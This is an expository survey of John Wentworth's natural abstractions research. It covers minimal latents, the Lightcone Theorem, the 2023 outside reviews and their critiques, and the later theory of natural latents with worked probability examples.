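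P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ)

Many variables meet this condition. One is a complete list of every fact about every tree, which is useless as a concept. Wentworth wanted the variable at the other extreme, with as little information about the trees as possible. He called Λ\* minimal if it meets the condition and if, for every other Λ that does,

Λ\* → Λ → (X₁, …, Xₙ)

This diagram means that anything Λ\* reveals about the trees is also in Λ. If such a Λ\* exists, every learner whose latent makes the trees independent already has the information in it, whatever else the learner tracks. This is closer to a statement about convergence than anything in the earlier versions.

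The definition implies that Λ\* contains only redundant information. With only two trees, X₁ is itself a valid latent, because someone who knows the first tree completely can learn nothing more about it from the second. X₂ is valid for the same reason. Λ\* can't contain anything missing from either, so it contains only what the two trees share. With more trees, the complete state of all but one of them is a valid latent, so the information in Λ\* must be recoverable from the rest whichever tree someone leaves out. This is exactly the information that survives when the resampling procedure redraws one variable at a time.

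The weakness is that a minimal latent often doesn't exist. It exists only if the parts are independent given their perfectly redundant information, and flips of a coin with unknown bias don't meet this condition. Any sequence of flips is possible, so leaving one out always loses a little evidence about the bias, and no finite number of flips has any perfectly redundant information. Λ\* would therefore have to be empty, but an empty variable can't explain why the flips are correlated. So the flips have no minimal latent, and even the coin's bias, which seems like an obvious example, doesn't qualify.

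Trees pose a further problem because two oaks resemble each other in ways that the general concept of a tree doesn't explain, so they are not independent given that concept. Wentworth relaxed the condition to allow for this. In an infinite system, he required only that any finite group of variables have less than some small amount ε of mutual information with all but finitely many of the others. Λ\* then has to survive the loss of any finite set of variables, not just one.

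This change also fixes a flaw in resampling one variable at a time. An appendix to the 2023 review, headed *Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions*, describes a system in which every variable appears twice. Resampling one copy restores its value from the other, so the process conserves every detail, however trivial. Under the relaxed condition, a detail that occurs in only two places no longer counts.

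Wentworth argued that minimal latents, redundant information and information at a distance all give the same summary in infinite systems where each variable has a limited number of neighbours. He took this agreement among different-looking definitions as one of his main pieces of mathematical evidence. It is some evidence, but the three definitions are less independent than they look, because the argument that minimal latents exist in these systems relies on the earlier claim that distant parts are independent given the redundant information. The proof of that claim was faulty. The appendix suggests proving that minimal latents exist in a reasonably broad and realistic setting, to show that the theory is not empty.

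The relaxed condition also doesn't specify ε. A commenter suggested that different values might produce a hierarchy, with a loose ε giving the concept of a tree and stricter ones giving genera and species. But the definition only identifies what a given collection has in common, and doesn't determine how to choose the collection. Someone could equally well group trees by garden, and summarising the gardens would not recover the species.

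### The Lightcone Theorem

Both the Telephone Theorem and the resampling argument are about infinite limits, and Wentworth found that simply adding error terms to them gave weak results. In *The Lightcone Theorem* (May 2023), he proposed stopping the resampling after a finite number of steps.

The process starts from a state X⁰ drawn from the system's own distribution and runs for T steps. Each step redraws some variables given their neighbours, but never two adjacent ones at once. Because X⁰ follows the system's distribution, so does the final state X^T, which can therefore stand in for the system. The theorem is that any sets of variables in X^T that are at least 2T apart are independent given X⁰. This holds exactly for any T, whereas Wentworth had expected at most an approximation for large T.

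Suppose each atom in a row of a hundred interacts directly only with its neighbours, and T is 3. When the process redraws an atom, the new value can influence only that atom's neighbours at the next step, and their neighbours at the step after. In three steps, no random draw can affect both atom 10 and atom 16, so anything those two still have in common must have come from X⁰. The name comes from physics, where an event can affect only the places that light from it has had time to reach.

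A commenter found the theorem obvious, and Wentworth agreed that it was, once someone had thought to look for it. The commenter's more serious objection was that the theorem discards only information that could never have been relevant, whereas a good abstraction discards much that could have mattered but turns out to be noise.

Wentworth replied that the discarding comes afterwards. X⁰ makes distant parts independent, but it is as detailed as the system itself, and resampling destroys most of that detail on the way to X^T. He therefore defined a latent variable that keeps only what X⁰ reveals about the final state:

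Λ(X⁰) = the function that gives ln P(X^T = x | X⁰) for every possible state x

Distant parts of X^T are still independent given Λ. It is also the smallest exact summary that keeps everything X⁰ reveals about X^T.

This summary is very large because it is exact. If each of the hundred atoms has two possible states, Λ is a list of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, or about 10³⁰. A much shorter list might do almost as well, but the theorem gives no way to find one. Wentworth named approximation and efficient representation as the two main open problems. He tried two ways of breaking the resampling process into components that fade at different rates, so that he could keep the slowest. One handled probabilities close to zero badly, because logarithms diverge near zero, and the other was awkward to extend to more steps.

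The choice of T also matters. At T = 0, the starting and final states are the same, and the summary keeps everything. At T = 50, no two atoms in the row are far enough apart for the theorem to apply. Useful values lie between these, but the theorem doesn't specify them.

The theorem also doesn't divide the summary into concepts. Another commenter pointed out that it holds for any sets of variables that are far enough apart, so whoever applies it chooses the boundaries between objects. Wentworth expected different boundaries to give approximately the same Λ, at least when T is large enough. But he described Λ as "just the whole bag of abstractions" at a given scale, and said that splitting it into separate ones was a different problem. For a workshop, Λ might contain the rotation speed of every gear and the temperature of every pipe without separating one quantity from the next.

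### Two halves of a definition

Wentworth and Lorell's later definition, which replaced these versions, requires one condition from each of the two 2022 approaches. Mediation, which comes from minimal latents, means that the parts are independent given the variable. The other condition is redundancy, from resampling, which means that the variable can be recovered from the remaining parts after some are removed. The argument about minimal latents derived redundancy by comparing Λ\* with every other possible latent, whereas the later definition requires it directly.

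Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a dog to show why both mediation and redundancy are needed. They want a mental pointer to "all and only" the information relevant to many dogs. Mediation ensures that the variable includes everything dogs have in common, since anything missing would leave them correlated. Redundancy keeps out the details of any particular dog, because those details can't be learned from the other dogs.

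The later definition also allows both conditions to fail by a small, measurable amount. Wentworth and Lorell describe handling approximation as a major piece that had been missing. For example, a hundred flips of a coin from the drawer have no minimal latent in the exact sense, but the flips are independent given which coin it is, and any ninety-nine of them will almost certainly identify it.

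## What outside reviewers found in 2023

Most of the agenda's theorems existed only as informal statements in forum posts, which made it hard to tell proofs from conjectures or intuitions. On 16 March 2023, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long outside review, *Natural Abstractions*. They listed the agenda's claims, wrote out full proofs where they could, and criticised the rest. Wentworth discussed the work with them in person and read a draft.

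### Nine claims

The reviewers split the agenda's view into two hypotheses. The universality hypothesis is that many kinds of mind learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that redundant or conserved information is the right mathematical description of those abstractions. Either could be true without the other. For example, minds might converge on concepts that have nothing to do with redundancy. The reviewers divided the two hypotheses, together with a background assumption, into nine claims.

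| Claim | Support in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| The universe allows good small summaries at all | Many examples; hardly anyone disputes some version of this |
| Most minds learn from the same small set of abstractions | No theorem |
| That set is roughly discrete | No theorem |
| A general intelligence can learn any abstraction in the set | No theorem |
| Humans and machine-learning models both use the set | No theorem; mixed evidence from neural networks |
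| Natural abstractions are functions of redundant information | Informal arguments that other plausible definitions pick out only redundant information |
| Resampling or minimal latents capture redundancy correctly | Proof sketches; Wentworth was less sure of this than of most other claims |
| Most information is not redundant | Examples, but no theorem that the redundant part is small |
| Local interactions, noise and chaos are the reason | A physical argument |

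The mathematics did not establish that natural abstractions are discrete. Just as any combination of a gas's energy and particle number is conserved, any combination of a gear's rotation speed ω and temperature T, such as ω^α · T^β, is a function of redundant information. Varying α and β smoothly gives a continuous range of possible concepts, and nothing in the mathematics favored speed and temperature over the rest.

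The evidence from neural networks was mixed. Networks trained separately to recognise images often develop similar features, but some features turn up in only one network. In one experiment, networks with the same architecture learned different representations of a mathematical task, even though they were shown the same data in the same order.

It was also unclear what would count against universality. Wentworth guessed at the time that it covers "distributed systems produced by local selection pressures". A commenter on the review complained that a claim about "most" minds can survive any counterexample, because defenders can always say the exception is not one of the "most".

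### What the reviewers proved

Chan wrote out a full proof of the Telephone Theorem for Markov chains in which each variable is either discrete or has a probability density. Since the information about M₀ levels off, all the losses beyond some layer add up to as little as anyone likes. The loss between layer n and a later layer n + k is

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊ₖ) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊ₖ)

The right-hand side is how much information about M₀ the earlier layer adds to what the later one already provides. If it is tiny, both layers must give nearly the same probabilities for M₀. For example, if a stretch of the chain loses 0.01 bits, the probabilities that the two layers give to any statement about M₀ differ by less than six percentage points on average.

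Neighbouring layers may never agree exactly, as the strings show, although Wentworth's wording suggests that they do so more and more often. The reviewers proved that the probabilities for M₀ converge, meaning that for any fixed tolerance, the chance that they differ from their limit by more than that tolerance shrinks to zero.

Lang proved Wentworth's generalisation of the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which links small summaries to exponential families. The formal version assumes continuous variables, so it doesn't cover coin flips. It also assumes that, given the unknown θ, the joint distribution is a product of positive factors, and that D numbers are enough to summarise the data. Lang's version covers undirected networks as well as causal graphs, but some technical conditions still needed clarifying. By then, Wentworth had largely lost hope of using the theorem to describe abstractions.

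The reviewers found only rudimentary proof sketches and intuitive arguments in the work on redundant information and minimal latents, so they were unconvinced by Wentworth's statement that the core theory was "80% nailed down".

The reviewers objected most directly to Wentworth's 2021 claim that the information relevant far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. He had called this "basically proven", while noting that he had not yet addressed the summary's dimension. The reviewers answered that the claim was about that very dimension. Wentworth conceded that he had been a bit overexcited and that deterministic constraints need not be low-dimensional.

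The later definition of a natural latent doesn't close this gap. For example, the text of a perfectly copied book is an exact natural latent of any two copies, yet it is as large as either copy.

### Encoding

Mutual information doesn't measure how hard the information is to extract. The reviewers' extreme example is a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to carry out and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to undo. One candidate replaces x with the remainder when gˣ is divided by a prime p. With g = 2 and p = 11, the numbers from 1 to 10 become 2, 4, 8, 5, 10, 9, 7, 3, 6 and 1. A short table is enough to reverse this, but for a well-chosen prime of a thousand digits, no published method would recover x in practice.

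The scrambled number still has the maximum mutual information with x. If one mind stores x and another stores the scrambled version, they have the same concept under the agenda's definitions. Yet someone looking for x in the second mind would never find it, which would defeat the hope of finding human concepts inside an AI system.

Wentworth agreed completely and replied that encoding had been his main topic for the previous month. The criticism still applied at the end of 2025. Mediation and redundancy are both defined by amounts of information, which reversible scrambling does not change. The 2025 theorem on translating concepts gives conditions under which one agent's latent variable is approximately a function of another's, but it does not limit how long that function takes to compute.

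### The choice of variables

Every definition starts from a list of variables, and the reviewers argued that changing the list can change the answer. In their example, two particles on a line are always on the same side of a central point. If the variables are the positions x₁ and x₂, the side is redundant, because either particle reveals it. But physicists often describe a pair of particles by its centre of mass and separation instead:

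m = (x₁ + x₂) / 2 and d = x₂ − x₁

According to the reviewers, this description contains no redundant information.

A simple case bears them out. Suppose both particles are within a metre of the central point and all permitted arrangements are equally likely. Redrawing x₁ given x₂ always puts the first particle back on the same side, so resampling forever preserves the one bit that records the side. Redrawing m given d puts the pair on either side with equal probability, so one step erases that bit. The new variables, m and d, do share about 0.44 bits, because two particles that are far apart can't have their centre of mass close to the central point. But this shared information doesn't indicate which side the pair is on, and repeated resampling destroys it too.

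Wentworth replied that physics supplies a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, because things interact only with what is near them. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of space, and that no agent perceives the world that way. How people describe each patch doesn't matter, because relabelling a single variable leaves the information unchanged.

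One reviewer was tentatively sceptical. Describing a large number of particles by their centre of mass and each particle's distance from it seems reasonable, even though the centre of mass depends on all of them. Many small local changes of description can also add up to a change that mixes distant variables.

Wentworth's appeal to locality has some support from physics. A physicist who studies how quantum states split into branches commented that researchers in that field face the same problem, and that several of them also use locality to choose the variables. But locality favours variables that describe patches of space, while "the position of particle 1" describes an object that could be in any patch. Most human concepts are also about objects, so how a mind gets from patches to objects still needs to be explained.

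The later definition has the same problem. The side is an exact natural latent for x₁ and x₂, since they are independent given the side and either one determines it. It is not an exact natural latent for m and d, because d contains no information about the side.

### Infinite limits

The reviewers objected that theorems about infinite distances miss most interesting abstractions, such as a gear's rotation speed, because noise wipes out information about the speed long before it reaches another galaxy. They wanted to know whether levels of abstraction are clearly separate or blend gradually into one another, which can't be determined from a theorem about the infinite-distance limit.

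Wentworth agreed with this criticism too, and had been working on it for a couple of months. He had also told the reviewers about an unpublished result for finite systems. Suppose n variables carry information about a target Y, and someone removes them one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal loses the most information about Y. The losses can't add up to more than Y's entropy, H(Y), so at least one removal must lose no more than H(Y)/n. If Y has 10 bits of entropy and there are 1,000 variables, some removal loses at most 0.01 bits. At that point, removing any one of the remaining variables would lose almost no information about Y, so the information they carry about Y is highly redundant.

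A plateau can contain no information about Y, although the hope was to find interesting abstractions there. If one variable carries all the information about Y, removing it first leaves none, and the remaining variables are redundant only because they carry no information about Y.

In the discussion that followed, a reviewer expected most of the work to be turning Wentworth's ideas into non-trivial statements about finite systems, whereas Wentworth's writing suggested that much of the theory was already done. Wentworth replied that the reviewer's instincts might be better than his own, because the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. Later work largely answered this criticism. The Lightcone Theorem holds after any finite number of steps, and the conditions for a natural latent allow for a stated error.

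### Few experiments

The theory was meant to make tests possible, but the reviewers noted that there had been no major test nearly two years after the project began, even though Wentworth had seemed optimistic in April, September and December 2021 about running experiments soon. They thought that researchers who study the insides of neural networks were already making progress on universality without this theory.

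The reviewers also sketched an experiment using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A researcher would first train a model to estimate how likely different images are. A second program would then look for the smallest summary that, once known, makes an image's 784 pixels independent of one another. Ideally the summary would consist of the digit and the handwriting style, because someone who knows that an image shows a six in a certain style learns little about its lower half from seeing its upper half. Separately, the researcher would resample the pixels one at a time, many times, and check whether a six remained a six. Agreement between the two methods would support the idea that minimal latents and redundant information are the same thing.

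The reviewers warned that the plan's calculations might be intractable and that the trained model might give high probability to images that don't look like digits. They added that the encoding problem could recur, because even a successful summary might store the digit and the style in a form nobody could read.

Wentworth liked the idea, and said that he had run relatively simple checks on MNIST networks the previous summer. He was still working out the details of the theory, and for those details it is hard to tell whether an experiment measures the right thing. He ran experiments when they helped him find the right answer, not to produce impressive proof for other people. This is a sensible way to choose experiments, but it gave outsiders little evidence by which to judge the theory. The agenda's main published results over the next two and a half years were still mathematical, so the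 criticism still largely applied at the end of 2025.

Wentworth and the reviewers also disagreed about whether work on neural networks needed the theory. The reviewers argued that working out a network's program helps to show what its parts mean, because researchers usually understand the inputs and can follow what the network does to them. Wentworth pointed out that a neural network is already a circuit with known inputs, so if knowing the circuit and its inputs were enough, there would be nothing left to explain. He thought the successes so far involved very small circuits, such as edge detectors, and that the approach stopped working as circuits got bigger. A reviewer agreed about the difficulty but was unsure how Wentworth planned to use a theory of abstraction to overcome it.

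### How precise early work should be

The reviewers wanted Wentworth to follow an intuitive introduction with exact statements. Critics can refute a formal claim with a single counterexample, but they have to refute every possible interpretation of an informal one. Wentworth had also hoped that a mathematician would tidy up his work on redundant information, and the reviewers observed that none had.

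Wentworth's rule was to add formality only once he knew which formality was right. He expected to replace his exact, infinite results with approximate ones, so he wrote proof sketches at the level of detail he thought would survive the change. He added that academia rewards work that is easy to defend, often at the expense of finding the truth quickly. He accepted part of the criticism and said it is hard to be precise and readable at the same time.

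The reviewer who answered had not realised that Wentworth saw his proofs this way, and was sympathetic. The reviewer admitted to adding things to past papers only to make them defensible, but still thought more precision would get Wentworth to true results faster.

The later history of the theorems partly supports both sides. Wentworth was right that the infinite versions were temporary, and anyone who had spent a year perfecting them would have seen them replaced. But his claim about distant parts of a system and his second argument for exponential families relied on the same faulty step, and writing that step out in full would probably have exposed the error before he built on it. Wentworth and Lorell later moved towards the reviewers' position. They gave explicit error bounds and, in 2025, wrote a formal paper.

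In a later retrospective, one of the reviewers stood by the criticisms but expressed some regret about the emphasis. The two sides had hardly seemed to disagree in the comments, but the reviewer still found Wentworth's writing "wildly more optimistic" than the results justified and thought the review had not made this clear enough.

### Nate Soares's review

Nate Soares published a shorter and blunter review twelve days after the first. He had pursued a similar idea years earlier at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. His review drew on conversations from more than a year before, including about 36 hours of disrupted travel during which he questioned Wentworth almost nonstop. He called the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming", though he thought the first review was more thorough than his own.

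Soares's first example was Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents, because a market can pass up a guaranteed gain. Suppose someone offers a market of two people a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3. Alice refuses. The next offer reverses the roles, and Bob refuses. Had they accepted both, each would be $2 better off. Soares replied that sufficiently capable traders would accept both deals and compensate each other privately, or sign a contract before they knew whom the first deal would favour. Wentworth changed his mind during the conversation.

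Soares then examined the theorem that distant variables are independent given whatever resampling conserves. He tried to apply it to windows, whose typical height and tint someone could infer from other windows. He first found a counterexample that repeated the same variable, and Wentworth explained that the theorem needs infinitely many different ones. He then found a case where the answer for the infinite system was not the limit of the answers for increasingly large finite ones. Since there are only finitely many windows, he concluded that the theorem did not apply to them. Physicists often use equations that work well for finite systems and ignore complaints about what happens at infinity, but Wentworth's theorem worked for infinite systems and not for finite ones.

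The third target was the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem. Wentworth had thought that exponential families would follow if θ, the information that makes distant things independent, was small. Soares pointed out that the theorem instead requires a small summary of the observations that keeps everything they reveal about θ. In the lighthouse example, θ is a single number, the lighthouse's position along the coast, but no short summary of the flashes keeps all the evidence about it. Soares thought the existence of short summaries was what needed explaining, so a theorem that assumed them came close to assuming its conclusion. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap, which he had missed because he kept confusing the two quantities.

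Soares was more positive about the aim. In his version of the gas example, even a superintelligence can't beat the best statistical prediction of a particle's velocity unless it can simulate the whole box exactly. He hoped that concepts such as "window" would be a looser version of this. He credited Wentworth with good intuitions and a plan for the entire alignment problem. He also credited him with the idea of using natural abstractions to recognise concepts in an alien mind, whereas Soares had mainly thought about shaping them. But he suspected that any definition loose enough to include windows would admit a vast number of abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it used.

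Soares wondered whether he had misread Wentworth, who might have meant only that the mathematics was suggestive. Wentworth read a draft and rejected that interpretation. A commenter who regularly asked Wentworth about his progress did not feel misled, because Wentworth had always described the mathematics as far from robust. Soares replied that he had heard similar caveats and still found the results oversold. Wentworth later said that he and Soares had talked when his confidence in the mathematics was at a peak, and that he had definitely underestimated how hard the finite case would be. He doubted that this explained the whole disagreement.

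### Learning theory

Vanessa Kosoy, who directs AI research at the organisation ALTER, pointed out in a comment on the first review that none of the agenda's theorems is about learning, although its proponents' favourite evidence is that a baby can learn "apple" from one or two examples. If all minds are supposed to learn the same abstractions, a theory has to specify which ones can be learned, how many examples that takes and how much computation.

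A commenter had already asked for such a proof in reply to Wentworth's "80%" remark. The proof would show that a learner whose hypotheses are built from natural abstractions needs few examples, and that this advantage disappears if any essential part of the definition is missing. This would connect the claim about the world to the claim about minds, because it would explain why evolution and training would favour these concepts.

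Kosoy also suggested that a convergence theorem might show that two agents in the same universe, with access to similar information, would eventually form similar beliefs. But the agents might still express those beliefs in completely different internal languages, so a theory of natural abstractions would need a second result about those languages. Neither result existed at the end of 2025; the theorem on translating concepts takes the agents' latent variables as given.

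## Natural latents: mediation and redundancy together

Wentworth and Lorell introduced natural latents on 27 December 2023, nine months after the first outside review. The definition combines two conditions from the earlier work, mediation and redundancy, and allows each to fail by a stated number of bits.

One example is an art project. Alice covers a sheet of paper with random green and purple lines and sends Bob a copy of only the green ones. Bob adds his own random purple lines. Someone who has the green lines can learn nothing more about Bob's picture from Alice's, and either picture is enough to recover the green lines. The green lines are therefore a natural latent of the two pictures.

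In general, let X₁, …, Xₙ be parts of a system and Λ a latent variable. Mediation is the condition that the parts are independent given Λ. The approximate form limits the KL divergence between the true distribution and the one that assumes independence:

D( P(Λ, X₁, …, Xₙ) ‖ P(Λ) · P(X₁ | Λ) · … · P(Xₙ | Λ) ) ≤ ε_med

With two parts, the left-hand side is the mutual information that remains between them once Λ is known. Redundancy, in the form that Wentworth and Lorell used in 2025, is the condition that each part determines Λ. Approximately,

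H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red for every part i

If both errors are zero, Λ is an exact natural latent.

### A mediator determines anything redundant

The main theorem is that if a latent variable Λ mediates between the parts, and each part determines a second latent variable Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′. Intuitively, Λ carries all the information the parts share, and this includes Λ′ because each part determines it.

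To prove the exact case, suppose Λ′ can be computed from either of two parts, so Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Fix a value of Λ, and let p be the probability that Λ′ takes some value v. The parts are independent given Λ, so the probability that both computations give v is p × p. But the two computations always agree, so this probability is also p. Hence p² = p, and p is 0 or 1. Λ′ therefore has only one possible value for each value of Λ.

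In the art project, Alice's whole picture is a mediator, because someone who has it can learn nothing more about it from Bob's picture. The number of green lines is redundant, because either picture shows it. Alice's whole picture determines the number of green lines, as the theorem requires.

Three results follow for a natural latent, which is both a mediator and redundant:

- Every other mediator determines it, so it is the smallest mediator.
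- It determines every other redundant variable, so it is the largest redundant variable.
- Any two natural latents of the same parts determine each other, so they differ only in how they label the same information. A photograph of the green lines and a list of their coordinates are an example.

Two conditions on a single variable are therefore enough to guarantee a minimal latent, with no need to compare it with every other mediator.

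*Why Care About Natural Latents?*, from May 2024, applies these results to a neural network. Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of one biased die. Bob predicts them equally well using a large network with messy internals. The bias is, at least approximately, a natural latent between the first hundred numbers and the next hundred. If a researcher finds activations in Bob's network that make the two sets of numbers independent, those activations must contain the bias, possibly along with other things. If the activations can instead be estimated from either set, the bias must contain them. Such activations might record only how often a 1 or a 2 comes up. Activations that meet both conditions carry the same information as the bias.

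The theorem matters for alignment because it lets Alice draw conclusions about the inside of Bob's model by examining her own, provided that they agree about the numbers. She still has to find the right activations in Bob's network, however badly it has scrambled the bias. A 2025 theorem on translation between agents builds on this result.

### How the errors add up

Wentworth had found that simply adding error terms to the earlier theorems gave weak results. The new proofs avoid this by treating each step as an operation on Bayes nets, with a known cost in bits. *Some Rules for an Algebra of Bayes Nets* and the 2025 paper give the rules, of which four do most of the work:

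- **Frankenstein rule.** Suppose a distribution satisfies two diagrams, and the variables can be listed in an order that no arrow in either diagram runs against. Then someone can build a new diagram by taking each variable's incoming arrows from whichever diagram they like. Its error is at most the sum of the two original errors.
- **Factorization transfer.** If a simple model satisfies a diagram exactly, and the true distribution is within ε bits of the model, then the true distribution satisfies the diagram to within ε. Rolls of a real die may be slightly correlated, for example, but if a model with independent rolls is within 0.01 bits of the truth, the real rolls are independent to within 0.01 bits.
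- **Bookkeeping.** If every distribution that satisfies one diagram exactly also satisfies another, moving from the first to the second never increases the error. Adding an arrow is the simplest case.
- **Dangly bit lemma.** If X determines Y to within ε bits, anyone can attach a copy of Y to X in any diagram, at a cost of at most ε bits.

With these rules, the approximate theorem takes three steps. Start with the mediation diagram X₁ ← Λ → X₂, which holds to within ε_med. Each part determines Λ′ to within ε_red, so attach one copy of Λ′ to each part:

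Λ′ ← X₁ ← Λ → X₂ → Λ′

This diagram holds to within ε_med + 2ε_red. Leaving out X₁ and X₂ can't increase the error, and what remains is Λ′ ← Λ → Λ′, the claim that Λ determines Λ′. So

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

For example, if mediation fails by 0.01 bits and redundancy by 0.02, knowing Λ leaves at most 0.05 bits of uncertainty about Λ′. The argument doesn't require an infinite system or a limit, and the bound shrinks in proportion to the errors. The exact condition of 2020 did not apply to a resistor with even a little thermal noise.

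One of the original rules, about rearranging arrows within a fully connected group of variables, was wrong, as a reader helped to show. The rule does hold when no arrows enter the group from outside, and the proof needed only that case. In October 2024, the general bookkeeping rule replaced the whole list.

The first version of the theorem also needed an awkward extra assumption, because its latents could contain randomness of their own. For example, Λ could include a coin flip unrelated to the parts, and Λ′ could record whether that flip matches some private detail of X₁. Neither part reveals anything about Λ′, so Λ′ trivially passes the 2023 redundancy test. But anyone who knows both Λ and Λ′ can work out the private detail. Wentworth and Lorell excluded such cases by requiring that the two latents be related only through the parts. In July 2024, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*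 removed the need for this assumption by considering only latents that the parts approximately determine. This made the proofs shorter and the bounds better, and the 2025 paper uses the same approach.

### Two batches of a thousand flips

The worked example in the 2025 paper uses a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

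The bias is an exact mediator because the flips are independent given the bias. The median is only approximately redundant, because the first batch determines it completely but the second leaves some doubt. If the second batch has 600 heads, the first almost certainly had a majority of heads too, but if the second has 520, the chance is only about 80%.

A short program averages this uncertainty over all 1,001² combinations of head counts and gives 0.058 bits. Wentworth and Lorell check the figure with a rough calculation. A thousand flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is significantly uncertain only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. That range covers 6% of the possible biases, and the uncertainty there is at most one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits.

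The theorem then bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, at 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. This counts the redundancy error twice. The first batch determines its own median exactly, so its error is 0, and counting the two redundancy errors separately lowers the bound to 0 + 0 + 0.058 = 0.058 bits. The true value is about 0.041 bits, which is close to this bound.

### All parts but one, or each part alone

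The 2023 post and the 2025 paper define redundancy differently. In 2023, Wentworth and Lorell called the condition "insensitivity". It required that dropping any single part lose almost no information about Λ:

I(Λ; Xᵢ | all the other parts) ≤ ε

The 2025 paper requires that the latent be recoverable from each part alone, rather than from the parts that remain after any one is dropped. With only two parts, these conditions are very similar, because dropping one part leaves just the other. With many parts, a latent can satisfy one condition and fail the other.

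Suppose a die is equally likely to be fair or to be loaded so that it lands on six half the time, and someone rolls it 1,000 times. Any 999 rolls identify the kind of die almost perfectly, so the kind of die is redundant in the 2023 sense. A single roll leaves 0.91 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about which kind it is, so it is far from redundant in the 2025 sense. If the rolls are instead grouped into two parts, the first 500 and the last 500, either part leaves less than a trillionth of a bit, and the kind of die is a natural latent by both definitions.

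The paper's die example is a little confusing on this point. It first describes the redundancy condition in terms of any 999 rolls, although the paper's definition requires each roll alone to be enough. It then recommends splitting the rolls into halves, because the proven error bound grows with the number of parts.

Splitting the rolls into halves works very well when there are only two possible dice, but it helps less if the bias could be anything. Each half then adds about 2.5 bits to what the other half reveals about the bias, for a total of about 5 bits. This stays the same for a million rolls, because doubling the data always sharpens the estimate by the same factor. One roll adds only about 0.0036 bits to what the other 999 reveal, or 3.6 bits over all the rolls. Halves do better than single rolls only for coarser facts about the bias, such as the coin's median.

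The exact proportion of each number among the 1,000 rolls is also too precise to replace the bias. Someone who knows that there were exactly 170 sixes, and sees 169 among the first 999 rolls, knows that the last roll was a six. The exact proportions therefore fail both conditions. In 2023 Wentworth and Lorell instead drew a bias at random from those still plausible after the rolls, and the small random error in the draw keeps anyone from working out the last roll from the others.

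The choice of condition also affects which generalisations count as concepts. A commenter on the 2023 post pointed out that women may be nicer than men on average, but nobody could learn this by meeting one woman and one man. Wentworth replied that the 2023 condition applies to the averages, which hardly change when one person is dropped from a large sample. The stricter condition would allow only something closer to a universal rule.

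Neither condition suits many ordinary objects. A single atom isn't enough to identify a dog, but a dog can lose far more than one atom and still be recognisable. Wentworth acknowledged this in a later discussion and suggested requiring that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough to identify the object. The obvious version of this requirement fails because a message can be encoded so that any 2% of the pieces reveal it and any smaller share reveals nothing. Such codes need enormous pieces, though, so limiting the size of the pieces might make the requirement work.

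### When no natural latent exists

Many distributions have no natural latent at all. The simplest example is two flips of a coin from the drawer (90% or 10% heads). Because all four results are possible, an exactly redundant variable has to be a constant, which can't explain why the flips tend to match. The obvious approximate candidates do poorly as well:

| Candidate | Information the flips still share | Uncertainty about the candidate after one flip |
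|---|---|---|
| Which coin it was | 0 bits | 0.47 bits from either flip |
| The result of the first flip | 0 bits | 0 bits from the first, 0.68 bits from the second |
| A constant | 0.32 bits | 0 bits |

More data is enough to fix this. If the two parts are batches of ten flips each, either batch leaves less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the coin, so the coin becomes a good natural latent.

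Exact natural latents exist only when the parts are independent given a deterministic constraint, like the conserved quantities in the Telephone Theorem. Such a constraint makes some combinations of values impossible. For example, if one chunk of a gas at equilibrium gives a temperature estimate of 10°C, another chunk has practically no chance of giving 20°C. If every combination of values can occur, an exact natural latent exists only when the parts are independent, and then it carries no information.

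A natural latent may also exist but be a poor match for the concept people use. Another commenter on the 2023 post observed that two children have much in common that people in general don't, as do members of any other group. A variable that makes all individual humans independent of one another would have to describe every such group, which is far more than most people mean by "human", so the mismatch looks real. A different commenter suggested building concepts in layers, so that "tree" is a natural latent over kinds of tree, and each kind is a natural latent over individual trees. That seems promising, but someone would still have to show that different minds would build the same layers.

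### Word meanings

In *Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (June 2024), Wentworth and Lorell tried to apply natural latents to language. They wanted to know what children can attach words to. The set of possible meanings has to be small, since children can learn a word from a few examples, and different people's minds have to be able to match up the meanings.

In their first model, words name clusters of similar things. Two learners each sort the same kind of data into clusters, perhaps in different ways. The cluster label is a natural latent if an item's features are independent given its cluster, and if the label is still clear from the remaining features when any one is dropped. If both learners also make the same predictions about new items, each one's labels approximately determine the other's. A child who has already formed the clusters needs only about one example to attach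 a word to each. The model addresses the complaint that the agenda had no account of learning, but it assumes, without showing, that a child would find the clusters.

Wentworth and Lorell tested the model on a standard dataset of about 150 irises, with four measurements of each flower's petals and sepals. They ran the same clustering program twice from different starting points. The labels had about 1.57 bits of entropy in each run. Under the theorem, the second run's labels should leave at most 0.366 bits of uncertainty about the first's, and the first's at most 0.444 bits about the second's. The measured uncertainty was 0.222 bits in both directions.

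The result is consistent with the theory, but the test was easy to pass. The program assumes that measurements are independent within each cluster, so the mediation error was zero by construction, whether or not the assumption holds for real irises. Both runs also used the same algorithm and the same data. The theorem did not strictly apply because the two fitted models made slightly different predictions, and Wentworth and Lorell had not found a good way to allow for approximate agreement.

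A second, rougher model deals with rigid objects such as teacups. A simulation might track a cup as thousands of particles, but the particles keep the same positions relative to one another. The cup's state at any moment reveals this geometry, and if the cup moves randomly for long enough, nothing else about its early state still matters. Geometry is therefore a natural latent over time. The cup's trajectory is similarly a natural latent over its particles, because someone who knows the geometry can work out the path of the whole cup from the path of any one particle. On this account, a noun like "teacup" names a cluster of geometries, and a verb phrase like "free fall" names a cluster of trajectories.

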